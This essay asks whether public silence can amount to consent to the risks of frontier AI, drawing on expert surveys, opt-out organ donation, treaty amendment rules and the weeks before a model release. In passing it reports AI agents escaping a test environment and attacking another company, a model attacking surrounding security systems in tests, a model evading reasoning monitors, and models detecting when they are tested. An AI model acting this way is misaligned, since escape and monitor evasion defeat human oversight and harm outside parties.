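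The hunches do not seem very settled either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Members of the public gave this a 35% chance, the median expert 62%, and the median "superforecaster", meaning someone with an outstanding record of prediction, 70%. It is hard to see how most people could think both that AI will probably destroy humanity and that it will probably not kill 50 people. The two surveys used different samples and questions, which may explain part of the conflict. Many respondents may also have had no estimate until someone asked them for one.

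Since September 2026, more people must have learned what AI developers believe about the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, resigned that month and wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Much of the world's press ran the story, along with Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of this is more than 10% within a decade. Anyone who read it closely knows that at least some insiders see a real chance of extinction.

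News coverage can easily lose these details, however. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, published after Coxon's resignation, reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm in the next five years. The experts had assessed 24 risks separately, without giving an overall figure, and had given 18 of them at least a 10% chance each. Their definition of catastrophe included purely financial losses. A reader could therefore have come away with an estimate that was too low for catastrophe as the experts defined it, or too high if she took the word to mean extinction.

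### What the experts believe

That study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no further precautions, and then assuming that they would take practical and affordable ones.

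Other researchers have used simpler surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about AI's long-run effects. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports the results of the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead reviewed the evidence for the second International AI Safety Report, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

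| Source | Who and when | What counted as catastrophe | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, September to November 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy | At least 10% by 2030 for each of 18 risks out of 24, without further precautions (averages) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, May to June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, within five years | If AI progress is slow, 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100; if rapid, 1% and 10% (medians) |
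| SMARTmania, on AI Impacts | 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, average 18% |
| Field | 111 AI experts, published 2025 | Not defined | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say such risks are overstated |
| Bengio and colleagues | Review of evidence published before December 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No figure; expert opinion "varies greatly" |

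Part of the spread in estimates comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at a million deaths but also included a financial threshold, so a catastrophe need not kill anyone. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks were already doing more damage than that every year. The highest figure in their study, 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, may therefore be compatible with the panel's estimate of 1% or less by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with the higher death threshold produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year.

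Individuals can be vaguer still, giving odds of a catastrophe without making clear whether the listener would survive it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several such statements to support its case for a halt. In one, Dario Amodei puts a 10% to 25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In another, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, sees a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

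The results also depend on who answers. About one in ten people contacted for AI Impacts' latest survey replied, and Field's response rate was also 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than others, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Even so, the AI Impacts results have been fairly stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives that year's median estimate as 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

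Even so, a real disagreement remains. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field's respondents tended either to see AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves or to expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. People who have worked at the AI companies also disagree. In interviews that SMARTmania describes, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said they were at least 10% and called that absurdly high.

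Some critics doubt that these numbers mean anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and compared claims that are not to religious arguments. Nobody can check a probability of extinction against past cases. But her objection applies to LeCun's zero as much as to Yampolskiy's 99%, so it gives people no reason to think that the risk is small.

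Experts who disagree about the odds may still agree about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Field's figures also suggest this. Of his respondents, 77% think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must think both.

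Any summary of expert opinion will also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for a loss of control. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. That was not a loss of control in their sense, because OpenAI could still stop the agents, but it may well have changed some minds. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that by September Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Someone who had accepted the risk because of the February judgment would have good reason to reconsider.

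### Whether people can accept a disputed risk

Disagreement among experts does not by itself make consent impossible. Suppose the chairman with the cracked ceiling asks a second surveyor, who says the ceiling will last as long as the building. If the chairman reads both reports to the board, asks for objections and hears none, the members have accepted the risk, knowing that nobody knows how great it is.

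Medical trials depend on people being able to consent when experts disagree. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if experts genuinely disagree about which is better. Researchers in such a trial can tell participants that the experts are divided, and thousands of people consent to trials on that basis every year.

A similar disclosure for AI could be quite short. It could say that many AI researchers, including some who build the most capable systems, think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, that others think the danger is negligible, and that nobody has a reliable way to tell who is right. Most adults could understand that without following the technical arguments, which many experts have not followed either. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents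 had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation.

The comparison with trials has limits, though. Before a patient reads the consent form, an ethics board has ruled out any treatment whose risks are out of proportion to its likely benefits, so the disagreement she is accepting is within limits the board has checked. No board would let researchers give healthy volunteers a drug that one respected pharmacologist thought harmless and another thought 99% likely to kill them, even if the form disclosed both opinions. A patient can also usually leave the trial if she changes her mind.

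Such a wide range may also leave people with little idea of what they are accepting. Playing Russian roulette once with a six-shooter carries a 17% chance of death, slightly less than the average answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. A commercial flight carries a chance of well under one in a million. Someone who hears that experts put the risk from AI anywhere between zero and 99% cannot tell whether developers are offering them a risk like that of a flight or one greater than that of Russian roulette.

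Still, the width of the range matters only if it affects her answer. If she would refuse a 1% chance of everyone dying, she does not need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 90%, as long as she is convinced it is above 1%. Somebody dying of a disease that only advanced AI could cure might accept almost any risk. People in these positions can make an informed choice now. Most people would probably accept a small risk and refuse a large one, and the difficulty is greatest for them because the experts' estimates fall on both sides of wherever they would draw the line.

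A person who doesn't know how large a risk is could still choose to accept it. Patients sometimes tell a surgeon that they don't want to hear the risks and would rather leave the decision to her, and doctors generally respect this, but the patient has to say so. Accepting a danger of unknown size to oneself and one's children is a stranger decision, so it would be reasonable to expect people to state it out loud too.

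The case against consent is stronger if the developer knows more than the public does. Suppose that the chairman reads out both surveyors' reports but has a third in his drawer, with photographs of the beam. He could truthfully say that surveyors disagree, but he would mislead the board, because he has evidence that might settle the question. Bengio and colleagues say that AI developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. When Coxon resigned, he went further and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down the potential power of what they are building. This is one former employee's account, but he had worked at both companies.

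Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and that AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Developers may therefore know little more than everyone else about the most important question, whether a much more capable system would turn on people. They can deal with that ignorance by admitting it. But if they have undisclosed test results, near misses or internal estimates that would change a reasonable person's mind, the public is blamelessly ignorant of crucial facts in the way Simmons describes, and telling people that experts disagree does not fix that.

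### The Faust parameter

Even if the experts agreed and everyone knew the odds, people would still differ about what odds to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would tolerate for the sake of continued AI development. He put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk.

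Aaronson's reasoning resembles the case for emergency research, where the patient is already in danger and the experimental treatment might save her. But researchers running such a trial have to persuade an independent board that the danger is real and the existing treatments are inadequate. Aaronson is entitled to decide for himself whether humanity needs frontier AI, but his answer does not bind a neighbour who thinks humanity would do quite well without it.

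Häggström does not give a figure of his own. He would not mind a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>, which is far smaller than his risk of dying each time he crosses a street. He is much less comfortable with one in a million, which for eight billion people means an expected 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat this multiplication as decisive, since philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. At 2%, which is not tiny, the expected toll is 160 million deaths. He judges the actual risk to be well into double-digit percentages, and thinks developers should have to prove otherwise before they release a model.

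National security experts also seem worried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American experts in the field, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI.

Häggström adds a warning about how to use the parameter. If 2% is an acceptable risk for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one too, and for every new model from every other company. These risks add up. If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity survives each one with probability 0.98 and survives *n* of them with probability 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of extinction at some point along the way is therefore

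1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>

The cumulative chance of extinction is about 18% after 10 releases. Extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release, when the chance rises from 49.7% to 50.7%. After 100 releases it is about 87%. With several companies each releasing a few models a year, 35 releases would not take very long.

The calculation assumes that each release carries a 2% risk regardless of how earlier releases went, which is probably too pessimistic in one respect. If 20 models have been released without disaster, that is some evidence that the safety methods work, and the risk from the 21st may be below 2%. In the extreme case, where either all the models are safe or all are deadly for the same reason, surviving the first would mean surviving the rest, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But later models are more capable, so a good record with weaker systems may be little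 evidence that stronger ones are safe. The true total could be well below or well above 50%, and nobody knows by how much.

This affects what people would have to be told. A developer could honestly disclose the risk of its next model and leave out the total, because no single company is responsible for all the releases. A person who accepted 2% each time might then end up exposed to a total risk that she would have refused if offered it at the start. Keeping the total risk over 35 independent releases to 2% would require each release to carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Aaronson's figure was for continued AI development as a whole, so a single release with a 2% risk would reach that figure by itself.

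## An invitation to object and an easy way to do it

Even when people have been asked to accept a risk and told honestly what experts know about it, their silence is weak evidence of consent if they had no way to say no. Part of condition 2 on Simmons's list is about inviting objections by a method people know, and condition 4 is about how easy that method is.

### The back handspring

Simmons illustrates a failure of condition 4 alone with a board whose members can object only by doing a back handspring. Every member knows the rule, and nobody is worse off for following it, but most company directors can't do a back handspring.

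One of the directors might be a former gymnast who could still perform the required move. If inability is all that matters, her silence counts as consent and her colleagues' silence does not. That seems harsh, because she may have mildly preferred Thursday and decided that objecting wasn't worth the embarrassment. A difficult method stops some people from objecting at all, and it also puts off everyone whose objection is weaker than their dislike of the method. Simmons's word "reasonable" probably covers this, since nobody should have to perform gymnastics to object to a meeting date.

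The effort we can reasonably ask of objectors surely depends on what is at stake. A two-page letter would be too much to ask of a director who dislikes the new meeting time, but not of a person who thinks that a proposal might kill her children. This helps the case for reading silence about AI as consent, except when people couldn't write the letter or never learned that anybody wanted one.

An easy method is also useless to people who don't know about it. If members can object by leaving a note with the chairman's secretary, but nobody has told the two newest members, those two may wait for a vote that never comes. Their silence does not count as consent, even though writing the note would have been easy.

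### Being free to complain

People in democracies can complain about almost anything whenever they like, for example by writing to a newspaper or signing a petition. This freedom does not make their silence consent. A man who has never complained to anyone about the planes over his house has not thereby agreed to the noise.

A board meeting is different because everyone there knows beforehand what silence will mean, and the secretary writes the result in the minutes. Some laws also treat directors' silence as consent. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 13-B, §708. Informal or Irregular Action by Directors* lets the directors of some nonprofit corporations act without a meeting if a majority agrees, all the directors know of the action, and none of them promptly objects.

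Condition 2 can fairly be read as not requiring an invitation, since it is enough that objections are "clearly appropriate", and they surely are when a developer warns of catastrophe. But it also requires an accepted way of objecting. Everyone knows how to write to a politician, but an accepted way of objecting should also let others check who has objected. When a chairman asks for objections, anyone can check whether a particular member made one. Suppose instead that a woman has told her husband that somebody ought to stop the AI companies, has posted something angry that few people read, and has voted for a candidate who promised to regulate them. She thinks she has objected, but nobody keeps a list of objectors, so nobody can tell her apart from a neighbour who has no objection.

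### Opt-out organ donation in Wales

Wales tried to meet both requirements in its system for organ donation after death. Since the National Assembly for Wales' *Human Transplantation (Wales) Act 2013* came into full effect on 1 December 2015, the law has treated most adults who die in Wales without having made a decision as having agreed to donate. Lawyers call this deemed consent. In a statement on the tenth anniversary, the Welsh health secretary, Jeremy Miles (2025), described the options as opting in, opting out, or doing nothing and having consent deemed.

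Opting out is easy. A person can record a refusal on the UK-wide NHS Organ Donor Register online, by phone or through the NHS app. According to the *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025) from NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the register, a written or spoken refusal also counts. Telling a relative is therefore enough, as long as the relative tells the hospital.

The Act also requires Welsh ministers to run a campaign at least once every 12 months to tell the public when the law will treat them as having consented. The government's explanatory notes to the *Human Transplantation (Wales) Act 2013* give the reason: "inaction amounts, in effect, to consent". Ministers had no comparable reason to advertise under the old system, because silence did not count as consent.

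Deemed consent does not apply to children, to adults who had lived in Wales for less than 12 months before they died, or to adults who, for a significant period before death, could not understand it. For all of these people, somebody has to give express consent. Ministers can also exclude novel transplants, such as those of a hand or a face, for which consent must be specific. Someone who has not objected to donating his kidneys may never have considered that his hands could be taken too. Anyone who knowingly removes organs without the required consent can go to prison for up to three years.

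The Welsh Government paid for regular surveys of about 1,000 people to see whether its publicity was working. *Survey of Public Attitudes to Organ Donation* (Cox, 2016) reports that 53% knew of a proposed change to organ donation in June 2012. This rose to 74% in the last weeks before the law took effect and 82% the following March, then fell to 76% in June 2016. In that last survey, 88% of those who knew of a change could say that it was to an opt-out system, so about two thirds of the public understood the main point without prompting. When interviewers described the new system, 83% said they had heard of it.

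These are impressive figures for a public information campaign, and far better than researchers have generally found for publicity about emergency medical trials. Even so, about a third of people could not have told an interviewer that silence would count as agreement. Young people and those who were less well off knew least. In June 2016, 64% of people under 35 knew of a change, compared with 80% or more of everyone older.

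People can also know the rule without having considered what it means for them. In the same survey, 23% either did not know what they had done about the new system or had not thought about it yet. If they died, the law would treat their silence the same as that of people who had thought it over and decided they were happy to donate.

Two thirds of respondents, down from three quarters in March, agreed that if someone chooses not to register a decision, families should be encouraged to accept this as a decision to donate. Support like this helps establish a convention, which silence needs if it is to mean anything. But approving of a convention is an attitude, and the 17% of respondents who disagreed with this one still have to opt out if they don't want to donate.

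### What families do with silence

Under the Welsh Act, a relative or old friend can block deemed consent only by showing that the dead person was against donating. In practice, though, hospitals throughout the United Kingdom go ahead with a donation based on deemed consent only if the family supports it.

NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that in 2025/26 deemed consent applied in 1,092 cases and families refused in 602 of them, or 55%. When families knew that their relative had recorded a wish to donate, almost 90% supported it. Some of this gap must be due to differences between the families, because people who register probably tend to have relatives who approve of donation. Families probably also find silence less convincing than a registered decision.

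Interviews with bereaved relatives support this. McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England*, found that families saw a decision on the register as a positive choice but did not see deemed consent as a genuine choice. Most still felt the decision was theirs, although the law was meant to take it from them. They tended to ask whether the dead person would have wanted the surgery, and often substituted their own values for the dead person's.

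On Simmons's account, a family cannot consent on behalf of a relative who could have decided for himself, so their agreement does not make his silence any more an act of consent. But they may know what his silence meant. The hospital's practice resembles the rebuttable presumption that Michael Davis proposed, except that a family can overturn the hospital's presumption without evidence.

Researchers have mostly studied whether the law produced more organs. An early before-and-after study, *Short-term impact of introducing a soft opt-out organ donation system in Wales*, found that 6% of people had opted out, that the mass opting out some had feared did not happen, and that the number of deceased donors had not risen. Bangor University's *A decade on Wales opt out organ donation law shows little impact* reaches a similar conclusion after ten years. In it, Jane Noyes, who led much of the research,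 says that many families did not fully understand deemed consent. An expert group's report, described in NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes*, is more positive and credits the laws with showing strong government support for donation.

Whether the silent people were willing matters more for consent than a rise in the number of donors, which would prove little. The evidence on their willingness is better for England.

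### The same rule in England

England's deemed consent law took effect on 20 May 2020, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were busy trying to follow the rules on whom they could meet. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the government had postponed its planned information campaign indefinitely.

McLaughlin and colleagues found that about 80% of the public support organ donation in principle but only 56% are willing to become donors. By March 2025, about 40% of people in England had registered as donors and 4% had opted out. The other 56% had recorded no decision. If nearly everyone who registered as a donor is willing, then at most about 16% of the population is both willing and silent. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover slightly different people, but it suggests that most of the silent are unwilling or undecided, so inferring willingness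 from silence in England would probably be wrong more often than right.

The agency that runs the register seems to know this. In *Health of the Donor base*, a paper for the agency's board, Pettitt (2025) writes that deemed consent "should be the exception" and proposes to get 70% of the population to opt in. She reports that many people believe they no longer need to do anything now that the system is opt-out. This is nearly true for people who are happy to donate, but someone who doesn't want to donate and acts on the same belief may become a donor unless her family steps in. The agency has about £700,000 a year to spend on marketing, or roughly a penny for each person in the country.

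The procedure works for people who want to opt out, and it is not hard to use. Between April and September 2025, 116,000 people opted out for the first time, against 50,000 in the same months of 2024, and Pettitt attributes the rise partly to negative stories in the media. By the end of March 2026 more than 2.9 million people had opted out, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026). The system is weaker on the other requirement, that people know they have been invited to object, and in England the pandemic made this problem much worse.

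### Channels for objecting to frontier AI

Nobody has set up anything like the donor register for frontier AI. But governments, legislatures and companies have asked for people's views in other ways, and people could use some of these to object.

| Channel | Question put | Who could answer | What it took | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House request for comment on its AI Action Plan, February to March 2025 | Which policies should have priority in a plan to keep America dominant in AI | Anyone | A written comment, by email or post | About 10,000 people and organisations |
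| European Commission consultation on general-purpose AI, July to September 2024 | What a code of practice should say about transparency, copyright and managing risk | Anyone with an interest | A detailed online questionnaire | Almost 430 |
| US Senate hearing on rules for AI, May 2023 | How Congress should regulate AI | Witnesses the senators chose | An invitation | Three witnesses |
| California committee hearings on bill SB 1047, 2024 | Whether developers of the largest models must guard against catastrophic harm | Anyone | A trip to the state capitol, or a letter | Dozens of organisations, and some individuals |
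| US midterm elections, November 2026 | Who should hold office | Registered citizens aged 18 or over | A vote | Fewer than half of eligible voters at the previous midterms, in 2022 |
| Anthropic's public input exercise, 2023 | What principles a chatbot should follow | A sample of Americans | Voting on short statements online | About 1,000 |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | How its models should answer contested requests | A sample of people in several countries | Comparing possible answers | About 1,000 |

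None of the organisers said they would treat silence as approval, and it would have been strange if they had. The White House received its 10,000 comments from a country with more than 260 million adults. Even if every comment came from a different American, fewer than one adult in 25,000 replied. Most of the rest had never heard of the exercise, so their silence did not show that they were content.

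The White House request did meet condition 4. Most adults can write an email, and the suggested topics included risk and regulation, so a person could have written that the companies should stop. Many of the comments came from writers and artists who objected to companies training models on their work. But the request invited ideas for a plan whose purpose was already fixed. If a chairman asks what biscuits to serve at Tuesday's meeting, someone may reply that they can't come on Tuesday. But he hasn't asked for objections to the date, so members who don't reply haven't accepted the date.

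The European consultation, on the code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, was harder to answer. A useful reply required some knowledge of both the technology and the law. The consultation drew almost 430 replies, about one for every million people in the EU. Most people would have found it very hard to reply, though that is hardly a criticism of the Commission, which wanted expert advice on a technical document. A second consultation, in spring 2025, covered the narrower question of which models and companies the rules apply to.

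The witnesses at the Senate hearing in May 2023 were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor known for criticising the industry. Anyone could watch, but viewers had no way to object during the hearing, so their silence did not signify consent.

State legislatures can be more open. In California, a member of the public can go to a committee hearing on a bill and give her name and position. This comes quite close to Simmons's boardroom, because the chair calls for opposition and the staff record who opposes. For SB 1047, however, the objectors opposed new duties on developers, and anyone worried about catastrophe had to speak in favour of the bill. Somebody who stayed at home therefore missed a chance to oppose regulating frontier AI and a chance to support it, and it would be arbitrary to count only one of these against her.

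Californians can also put laws to a popular vote themselves. To get a new statute on the 2026 ballot, supporters needed about 547,000 valid signatures, which campaigns usually pay professionals to collect. This is not an easy way to object for anyone without several million dollars. A few American towns have voted on questions about data centres, which house the computers that run AI, but people also oppose data centres for other reasons, such as noise and electricity bills. No state or country seems to have asked its voters whether companies may keep developing frontier AI.

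Voting in an election is the easiest of these channels and the one people know best. Simmons notes that John Plamenatz, in a later book, held that citizens give "indirect consent" to a government either by voting or by abstaining. If both count, it is hard to see how a citizen who disapproved could use the election to withhold consent. Simmons allows that taking part in politics could be a sign of consent "under special arrangements", and a ballot could in principle carry a question about AI with a note saying what a blank answer would mean. But the ballots for the November 2026 midterms ask people to choose between candidates, each with views on taxes, immigration and much else. A voter who cares above all about AI may find that no candidate in her district shares her view. Even if one does and gets her vote, nobody counting the ballots can tell that AI was the reason.

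The developers' own exercises were the least demanding. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. In 2025 OpenAI asked people from several countries to judge different answers to the same request. Both companies used the results to check or adjust how their models behave. Participants could perhaps have written that nobody should build a more powerful model, but neither company asked them about that, and nobody outside the samples could take part.

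OpenAI does treat a failure to object as consent in one case. It has trained its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users turn this off in their settings. Users can object with a single switch, which easily satisfies condition 4, although many have probably never opened the settings page. OpenAI had a practical reason to build the switch, because it wanted permission for something specific and needed to know which users had refused.

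## A fixed period for objecting, with a known end

OpenAI's privacy switch has no deadline and hardly needs one, because a user who finds it a year late can still keep all her later conversations out of training. When people settle a question by silence, a late objection usually does less good. The chairman has to know at some point whether he can book the room for Tuesday, and the members have to know how long they can think about it. The rest of condition 2 therefore requires a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and condition 3 requires that people can tell when it ends.

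Suppose the chairman proposes the new time by email on Friday afternoon and asks for objections but sets no deadline. By Monday morning nobody has answered. One member is happy with Tuesday, another has not opened the email, and a third plans to object once she has spoken to her babysitter. The chairman cannot tell which of them consent. If he had asked for objections by noon on Wednesday, he could infer more from silence that afternoon, because the third member would have known to object by then. He still could not tell whether a silent member had agreed or had not opened the email.

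Simmons admits that in his own boardroom example the period is "fairly informally and loosely set". The chairman looks round the table without stating a time limit, and the members know from other meetings that they can no longer object once he moves on to the next item. People who don't share such habits need to be told the date by which they must object.

The reasonable length of the period depends on what people have to do before they can answer. A director has to check her diary, while a government may have to consult its lawyers, several ministries and a parliament, and some treaties allow time for that.

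### Treaty changes that bind the silent

The International Health Regulations are the rules by which countries detect disease outbreaks and report them to one another. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), changes to the regulations bind every member state except those that object in time. A state can reject the changes altogether or make a reservation, which means accepting all but the parts it names.

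The WHO's assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, but the period for objecting began only on 19 September, when the WHO's head formally notified every government. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, that gave the UK ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or make a reservation. Officials spent part of that time working out with other departments what the changes would mean. The UK rejected none of them, and they took effect in September 2025.

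The Ugandan newspaper New Vision reports that 11 of the 196 states covered by the regulations rejected the amendments, so the earlier versions still apply to those states. Italy, Israel and the United States were among them. The United States objected the day before the deadline, although its own proposals in 2022 had started the revision. Austria's government also objected, saying that its parliament needed more time.

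Austria's reason makes sense under these rules. A state can withdraw a rejection at any time, but a rejection that arrives after the deadline has no effect, so an undecided government can avoid committing itself by rejecting in time. This makes the silence of the other governments more informative, because any that were still undecided on 18 July could easily have done the same.

States could even object to the length of the period. A 2022 amendment cut the time for rejecting amendments from 18 months to ten, but Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change and kept the 18 months.

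Ship safety works in a similar way. The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, known as SOLAS, sets standards for things like lifeboats and fire doors. Its 1960 version required two thirds of governments to accept an amendment expressly, and they were so slow that changes adopted from 1966 onwards never came into force. The 1974 version reversed the default for most of the technical rules. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, which reprints the treaty, gives the procedure:

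1. Governments adopt an amendment and the secretary-general of the UN's shipping agency sends it to every government in the treaty.
2. They have two years to object, or another period of at least one year if two thirds of those voting choose it.
3. If more than a third of governments object, or governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage, the amendment fails for everyone.
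4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, except for the governments that objected.

The threshold protects the group, but the procedure looks like consent because of the exception, which protects the individual objector. A government with a tiny fleet can't block a rule about lifeboats, but it can still refuse to be bound by it.

Changes to the treaty's own articles, by contrast, bind only the governments that have expressly accepted them, however long the others stay silent. Wales made a similar distinction when it treated silence as consent to donating kidneys but required express consent for hands and faces.

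Both treaties meet conditions 2 and 3 about as well as any arrangement could. They also rest on an earlier, express agreement, because every state knew the procedure when it joined. Edward's board members likewise accepted, when they joined, that silence would count as consent.

### Flats in New York

Some condominiums in New York have begun to count silence as a yes vote. The state requires at least two thirds of the owners to approve a change to a building's by-laws, and many owners never vote. The lawyer Evelyn D'Angelo describes the new rules in *Deemed Consent in Condominiums*. The board sends out the proposed change with a deadline and treats everyone who has not objected by then as in favour. In a building of 90 flats, a change with 20 votes for and 5 against would normally fail, since it needs 60. With deemed consent, the 65 owners who did not vote count as in favour, and the change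 passes by 85 to 5.

New York's courts have not yet ruled on these clauses. D'Angelo thinks a seven-day period might not survive a challenge and recommends 30 days, with a notice in bold capitals that explains what silence will mean. She concedes that owners may miss the notice because it got lost or because they don't read English well. An owner who objects and loses is still bound by the new by-law, unlike a government that rejects a ship-safety rule.

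### What the period would have to come before

For AI, the obvious deadline is the release of a new model, when the public gets access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes release as the last of three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests a model in isolated environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally customers do. A safety review must approve each move to the next stage.

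The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later, and one of the models that played a key part was unreleased. Nobody outside the company could have objected to that model beforehand, because nobody outside knew it existed. An objection period before release would therefore cover the risk that customers misuse a model, but would come too late for anything that goes wrong while the company is building and testing it.

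Some models might never trigger such a period. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think some of their unreleased models may never reach the public. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, though Anthropic told Axios that this does not remove the risk. If a developer used such a model for its own research for years, a public that could object only before release would never get the chance to do so.

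This is a reason to ask the question before training begins, or at least before the first tests in which a model can use tools, but nobody knows at that point what the model will be able to do. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they can see the effects, changing it has become hard.

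### From warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of the weeks before it released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, which make it possible to test fairly whether the public had a definite period in which to object. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves the label "Critical" in cybersecurity for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

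The dates below come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The release date comes from its *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it said about timing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before | Astra was "upcoming" |
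| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run | No date for release or for the run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, having held it back while it tightened the safety rules for training later versions of Astra | Told the public on 1 September |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release | Release "soon" |
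| 3 September | Began the release | Out that day |

Even on 3 September the release was gradual. According to the launch page, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying customers would get it "over the coming days".

Counting from the first warning, people had 27 days, close to the 30 that D'Angelo recommends for a change to the by-laws of a block of flats. But they didn't know the end date in advance, so a person who wanted a fortnight from 7 August to read about the subject couldn't know whether she had one. The only notice that the release was near came two days ahead, and D'Angelo thinks a court might reject even seven days as too short. People who objected to the next generation of models got no advance notice, because the large run was already under way when OpenAI announced it.

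The facts people would have needed also came late. On 1 September OpenAI reported reassuring results from a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. On 3 September OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. A reader who decided on 2 September that she had no objection might well have changed her mind the next day, but by then the release had begun.

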